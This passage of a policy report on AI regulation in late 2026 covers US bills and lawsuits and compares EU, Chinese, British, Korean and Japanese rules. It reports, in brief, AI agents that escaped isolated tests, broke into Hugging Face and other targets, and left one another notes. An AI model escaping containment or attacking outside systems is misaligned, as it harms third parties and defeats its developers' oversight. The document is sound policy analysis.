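Several bills could return. The FRONTIER Act already has a sponsor from each party, and Trahan's November revision would let states keep stricter rules. Supporters of tighter chip controls could also try again if their measures are dropped from this year's defense bill.

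These bills will probably not become law soon. Most bills fail, and Trump has opposed binding limits since 2025. Democrats are far short of the votes to override a veto. Trump and the companies mainly want preemption from Congress, and Trahan's revised bill offers less of it than her earlier one did.

The most plausible route to a new policy is a bargain that gives Trump some limits on state laws and Democrats some federal safety duties. A serious AI accident could also change Trump's mind, as Mythos did in the spring. Without either, the new Congress may find it easier to expose how current policy was made than to replace it.

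### California's case against OpenAI

Courts may act before Congress does. In its November 16 suit, California argues that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The argument has some support in public evidence, including the notes that agents had been leaving one another since early May and the report that executives had dismissed employees' security concerns.

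OpenAI could answer that its researchers found the May notes only by looking back, and that they believed the agents were isolated. Whether an accident was foreseeable depends on what a careful developer would have noticed at the time, and few courts have had to decide that for AI agents. Another objection is that society needs companies to test whether their models can hack, and a large penalty could lead them to test or disclose less. A narrow ruling about how to isolate dangerous tests would mostly avoid this problem, because it would punish only careless testing.

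### The nonprofits' attempt to stop frontier development

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had filed a much more ambitious case in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

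The quotations are the strongest part of the case. If a chemical company's chief executive said its next product might kill everyone, most people would think it reasonable to ask a judge to intervene. But a warning about what future models might do doesn't prove that the next one will do it. California law also requires private plaintiffs in these cases to show that they lost money or property, though the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can sometimes meet that requirement by diverting resources to fight a harmful practice.

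Even a judge who accepted all this might be reluctant to halt an industry, a decision courts usually leave to legislators. An order would also bind only the companies in the case, so Chinese developers and American rivals such as Microsoft could continue. And executives may stop giving warnings if courts use them against their companies. Most of these companies are already defending themselves against the chatbot subscribers' suit over their leaders' calls for a slowdown.

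### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, instead want Congress to ban AI far more capable than humans. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The case for a ban is that nobody yet knows how to control such a system reliably, and a mistake might be irreversible. A law would also bind every developer in the country at once, without the antitrust risk of a private agreement.

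Critics object most to the bill's definitions. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use. A ban on superintelligence alone could come too late, because developers might not recognize such a system until they had built it. But including precursors makes the ban much broader. The bill would also stop American companies without stopping Chinese ones, unless China agreed to something similar.

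In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), as a priority for the next Congress. The ban would target the process most likely to produce a sudden jump in ability and leave existing products alone. It would be difficult to write, because developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, and the law would have to say how much human involvement is enough. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again asked for both a pause and a ban, either of which Trump would almost certainly veto.

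### The administration's position

The White House has not offered a safety bill of its own. Its last detailed request to Congress, in March, was for a "minimally burdensome" standard that would override many state laws. At the task force's first meeting, officials discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported.

In September, Clayton had called AI a national security issue but rejected a pause because other countries would keep developing it. "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," he told CNBC. Sacks instead wrote that executives who wanted to slow down should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". A company could lawfully slow down alone, but Sacks ignored the legal risk of companies doing so together.

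On October 16, the day after the meeting, Clayton told CNBC that the task force was building on the accord. Three days later, Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington and that the task force was focusing on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

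## How the European Union, China, Britain and others regulated AI over the same period

While the US government repealed rules and later set up voluntary ones, the European Union and South Korea began applying AI laws that carry fines, and China added labeling rules to the checks it already required. Britain and Japan, like the United States, rely mainly on companies' cooperation. On August 2, 2026, two days before White House officials presented their unpublished framework, the EU gained the power to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. A week earlier, it had postponed its rules for AI used in areas such as hiring and lending.

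The table compares national measures as of early December 2026. The first row covers US federal measures but not state laws.

| Government | Main instrument | Binding? | Who tests models | Maximum penalty | Direction since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary review of frontier models; September 2026 accord | No | CAISI and other agencies, if the developer agrees | None for refusing | Looser in 2025, then new voluntary oversight in 2026 |
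| European Union | AI Act | Yes | Developers and outside evaluators; the Commission can also test | For model developers, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement of model rules; delay for high-risk uses |
| China | Separate rules on algorithms, generative AI and labeling | Yes | Developers, with checks by the internet regulator | Depends on the law; regulators can suspend a service | Tighter, with a general AI law planned |
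| Britain | Voluntary testing | No | AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | None specific to frontier models | Delayed bill |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Yes | Developers | 30 million won (about $20,000) | New duties, with a grace period for fines |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Barely | Developers, using government guidance | None | New law that mainly promotes AI |

### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

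The EU's AI Act, which applies directly in all 27 member countries, entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as AI that unfairly scores people in ways that threaten their rights, applied from February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, followed in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when those duties began.

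All developers of general-purpose models must keep certain technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission is the EU's executive body, and its AI Office supervises these models.

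Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties because these models may pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and California's SB 53. Developers must test the models for weaknesses, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

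The EU exempts open models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk. The White House's August framework does not cover open models at all.

### The code of practice

The AI Act states these duties in general terms. Independent experts wrote a code of practice to explain how companies can meet them, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

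Under the safety chapter, a company should write down which risks it will accept, test its models against those limits and usually bring in outside evaluators. After learning of an incident, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure caused by its model, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The White House task force's demand for immediate reports is much vaguer.

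*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. None of the large Chinese developers is on the list.

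A company that doesn't sign the code must still meet the law's requirements and show in some other way that it complies. Signing is supposed to earn more trust from the Commission, while companies that haven't signed can expect more requests for information. This gives the code more force than the September accord in Washington, although both are voluntary. Four of the accord's six signers had already accepted at least the European code's safety chapter, so much of what they promised Trump was probably familiar.

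### What the Commission can do since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could only talk to developers about their new duties. Its formal powers began on August 2, 2026, and they escalate in three steps, as Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains:

1. The office can demand documents, such as test reports and details of training data.
2. If the documents are not enough, or its scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give them access, which can include source code.
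3. It can require the developer to obey the law or reduce a risk. In an extreme case, it can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can punish a company for refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation, even if it has broken no other rule, and that these rules also apply to companies based in the United States.

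A company under scrutiny can also offer commitments, which the Commission can then make legally binding. The American accord has no equivalent.

The EU's efforts to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model show what difference its new powers could make. Before those powers took effect in August, it asked for months until the company agreed in June to share the model. The White House was limiting who could use Mythos, which may have caused some of the delay. OpenAI was quicker to offer the Commission access to its own new model, IAPP reported. A Commission spokesman said at the time that the EU would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers took effect.

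The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers well. Earlier in 2026 it had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. In August, The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit responsible for the new powers, and Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The research group Pour Demain has recommended that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, and it has opened a confidential channel for AI companies' employees to report violations.

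### The Digital Omnibus and the pressure behind it

The EU gained these powers just as it postponed another large part of the AI Act. The postponed rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job, a school place or a loan. Companies that build or use them will have to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight.

The Commission proposed the delay on November 19, 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament and national ministers adopted the AI part in June 2026, according to Leaseurope, a trade association, and it entered into force on July 27. It made several changes:

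- High-risk systems that stand alone, such as hiring software, must comply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those built into products such as machinery have until August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.
- National governments have another year, until August 2027, to set up "sandboxes", where companies can try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision.
- From December 2, 2026, the law bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material.
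- The AI Office supervises more of the products that companies build on their own models.

Technology companies had complained for years that EU digital rules were too burdensome. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, estimated in October 2025 that the industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta spent the most, about €10 million. In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, also asked the Commission to pause the high-risk rules and the rules on general-purpose models for two years.

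The Trump administration also pushed against European technology rules. Vance attacked regulation in Paris in February 2025, and that August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital laws hurt American companies. In November, The Financial Times reported that the European Commission was considering a pause in parts of the AI Act under pressure from large technology companies and Washington. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European ministers that month to reconsider their digital rules if they wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminum, but the Commission had already proposed the Omnibus.

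The official reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for technical standards. Companies were supposed to rely on these standards to show that a high-risk system was safe enough, so the missed deadlines would have caused trouble in August 2026 even if no company had lobbied. But the late standards do not fully explain the policy, because the Commission could have allowed a shorter delay or issued temporary guidance.

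The companies had asked for a pause in the rules on general-purpose models, which matter most to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but those rules kept their original dates. This is the best evidence that American pressure did not determine the outcome, because these would have been the obvious rules to delay. The pressure more likely strengthened a case that European businesses were already making and that many governments accepted because they feared their economies were falling behind.

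Lawyers mostly advised clients against reading too much into the change. The law firm CMS described it as an adjustment to the timetable, not a broader change in policy. That describes the text fairly, but the delay means that for 16 months, job applicants rejected by faulty software will lack protections that the law was meant to provide. Digital rights groups also feared that a first delay would lead to another. Colorado had delayed its own law and ended up with a weaker one.

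### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission used its new powers within weeks, sending requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia by August 26 (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests came after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them publicly, an official said in a report carried by Euronext.

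Officials then looked more closely at those two companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and made formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the office was asking about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers test models in environments the models cannot escape.

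Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesman said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The hardest legal question is whether the AI Act covers these accidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the companies had meant to keep these tests isolated, so an accidental escape may not count as such testing.

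Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Its case would be stronger if models already on sale were involved, because the duty to manage systemic risk clearly covers them. An unreleased OpenAI model was responsible for only part of the Hugging Face attack. If the companies successfully argued that the duty does not cover internal research, Europe's binding law would have the same gap as the voluntary American review, which examines models only shortly before release.

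A case could also lead to another dispute with Washington. In July 2026, after the Commission fined Google $1 billion under a separate law on digital markets, Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic might provoke the same response, and commissioners will know that when they decide whether to impose one. But earlier threats did not stop the Commission from fining Google.

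### China's existing rules and planned AI law

China had no national law devoted to AI as of November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). But since 2022 its agencies have issued binding rules on particular technologies, beginning with algorithms that recommend content and then deepfakes. Rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that wants to offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion normally goes through these steps:

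1. It tests the model against a national standard, using at least 2,000 questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.
2. It sends the results and other documents to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can test the model too.
3. It waits for the regulator to accept the filing before it launches the service.

The government calls this a filing, but it works much like the license that Trump's June 2026 order ruled out. The tests differ from those most American safety advocates want. The standard covers discrimination and privacy but gives prominence to political content, such as answers that challenge the state or the socialist system. A model that is very good at hacking could still pass. The rules also exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they would probably not have covered an accident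 like the one at Hugging Face.

Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the leading American companies under this system, which weakens the argument that any check before release would make the United States lose its lead. However, a few thousand questions about content take less time than a thorough test for dangerous abilities.

Since September 1, 2025, companies in China have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Some labels must be visible to users, and others go into the file's metadata so that platforms can detect them. The EU began applying similar rules in August 2026. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) describes a report that found China moving away from focusing solely on technological development. The government had already issued AI rules in 2022 and 2023, so this description makes its turn to regulation sound more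 recent than it was.

#### The November 2026 announcement

On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, from its data and computing power to its use. According to *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, but transition periods and sandboxes for particular industries would make it easier to comply.

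The announcement included no draft or date. The justice minister had promised in March to speed up research on AI legislation, and the planning agency had said in July that it would speed up an AI law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Three similar promises in eight months suggest that the government is serious but has not decided what the law should say. It faces a familiar conflict, since it wants Chinese companies to catch up with American ones and keep releasing open models.

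Courts have also begun to decide who is liable when AI causes harm. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that, under guidance from China's Supreme People's Court, a company offering generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault. An official commentary adds that developers owe more care when their systems are more autonomous, and the standard is stricter for robots. California's suit against OpenAI raises a similar question about how much care a developer of autonomous agents must take.

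#### The warning in Qiushi

Chinese officials have also begun to discuss more extreme dangers. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human control, and that AI which rapidly improves itself could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about this danger.

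The essay does not set policy, and the party has other reasons to publish it. Talk of shared danger supports China's call for more international rules, which might also limit American companies. But the party uses *Qiushi* to tell officials what they are expected to take seriously, so the essay makes it harder to argue that China would never discuss limits, as Trump and others have done when rejecting a slowdown.

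China also tries to shape other countries' practices through technical standards. *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, says the country has led work on 78 such standards, on subjects from data governance to smart cities. These standards are voluntary, but governments and large buyers often write them into laws and contracts.

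### Britain's AI Security Institute and delayed bill

Britain founded the first government institute for testing frontier models, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. It renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the United States renamed its own institute. The government said the institute would focus on crime, cyberattacks and weapons and would not work on bias or free speech.

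Like CAISI, the institute cannot require companies to provide their models, so it depends on their consent. It has more than 100 technical staff and has become one of the most capable public testers. Its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 added to the pressure for written rules in Washington. Developers benefit from cooperating because specialists test their models for free and may find flaws before attackers do.

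Before it won the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The new government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate, but then delayed the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that the delay was partly to stay in step with the Trump administration, and in June that it would last at least another year. By then ministers wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, over which musicians and writers were fighting AI companies.

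Britain had its own reasons to hesitate. Its market is fairly small and most leading developers, apart from Google DeepMind, are based elsewhere, so it risks losing investment or early access to new models if it acts alone. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, American technology companies promised to invest about £31 billion in Britain. The government may have judged that it would learn more about the developers' models through a good relationship than through a law they resented. That approach depends on the companies continuing to cooperate, even when a test result would embarrass them.

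British law does bind AI companies in other ways. The Online Safety Act, which covers some chatbots, allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. It deals mostly with illegal material and harm to children, so it leaves the gap that the promised bill was meant to fill.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan each passed a general AI law within about six months of each other, with very different effects on companies.

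South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect on January 22, 2026. It requires companies to tell people when they are using generative AI and to label certain outputs. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, for uses such as medical care, hiring and loans, must manage its risks and be able to explain its decisions. Developers of the largest models, defined by the 10^26-operation threshold that Biden and California also chose, must assess risks and prepare for accidents. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea.

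The maximum fine under South Korea's AI law is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is negligible for a large American developer. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea kept the penalties light to avoid scaring off AI investment. The law's duties may still matter, because a company that breaks them can lose customers, government contracts or a private lawsuit.

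Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The law set up an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and required the government to write a national plan for developing and using the technology. Companies have a general duty to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate harmful uses and offer guidance, but the law contains no penalties. Japan relies on existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, to deal with most harm.

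Japan's approach is therefore close to the Trump administration's, except that Japan passed a statute giving officials a permanent role in investigating AI problems. Most of the American arrangements rest instead on executive orders and letters that a president can withdraw.

### The Paris Call, the UN appeal and the US-China channel

Governments also tried to agree on shared rules, mostly without the United States. On November 9, 2026, France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signers promised to alert one another to serious incidents and to have outsiders test models "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The text sets no deadlines and does not define unacceptable risk, so a signer could do very little and still claim to comply.

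Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to create a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. He cannot compel them, and a year is very short for a treaty. The Trump administration has also rejected the idea in principle. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States opposed "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, to approve a panel of 40 scientists to study AI.

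The administration has been more willing to deal with China directly. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also planned regular talks on AI, the first by November. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese summary quoted by 凤凰网 uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

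Such a channel could be useful even though it restricts no one. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. This would work only if the company promptly told the US government, which no federal law requires.

Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) called the summit "short on breakthroughs" and contrasted Trump's dismissal of AI's dangers with Xi's insistence on human control. In November, Wang said countries should coordinate their warnings about software flaws and their responses to accidents, according to 东方财富网's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对 共研安全治理标准* (2026).

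### Does the United States stand alone?

The US preference for voluntary measures is common, although the vote on the UN panel makes the country look isolated. Britain tests frontier models by consent and, like the United States, declined to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025. Japan's AI rules carry no penalties, and most countries, including China, did not join the Paris Call. Still, the United States is the only large AI power whose national government places almost no binding duties on model developers.

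The United States still cooperates with other governments on technical work. Christoph notes that it belongs to a network, along with the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea, that is working on shared methods for testing advanced models. American developers also face binding rules from California, New York and the EU.

The Trump administration stands out for trying to stop other governments from regulating AI. It has sued a state over its AI law, told CAISI to oppose burdensome foreign rules and threatened tariffs over European ones. Britain and Japan have chosen light rules without trying to block those of other governments. American policy also matters more because most of the leading developers are American. If Japan decides not to regulate frontier models, OpenAI and Anthropic hardly change their plans, but a US federal law would affect what they build for everyone.

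### Are all governments loosening their rules?

Several governments moved toward lighter AI regulation in 2025. On the day of Vance's speech in Paris, the European Commission listed for withdrawal a proposed law that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI, although it must have prepared the list earlier. Britain postponed its AI bill, and Japan chose to promote AI. The Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus three weeks before Trump signed his order against state AI laws.

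Other measures added regulation during the same period. China's labeling rules and the EU's duties on general-purpose models both took effect in 2025. South Korea's law followed in January 2026, and the Commission began enforcing those EU duties that summer. The Omnibus itself added two bans. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against seeing the law as a broad pause.

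Governments have mostly loosened or delayed rules on everyday decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. The EU and Colorado did this, and South Korea postponed its fines. Over the same period, the EU, South Korea, California and New York placed new duties on developers of the most powerful models, and several governments acted against deepfakes. Rules on hiring software affect thousands of ordinary businesses that can complain to their representatives, compared with the handful of very rich companies affected by rules on frontier models. The summer's break-ins also gave politicians a vivid reason to worry about frontier models, while biased hiring software rarely gets similar news coverage.
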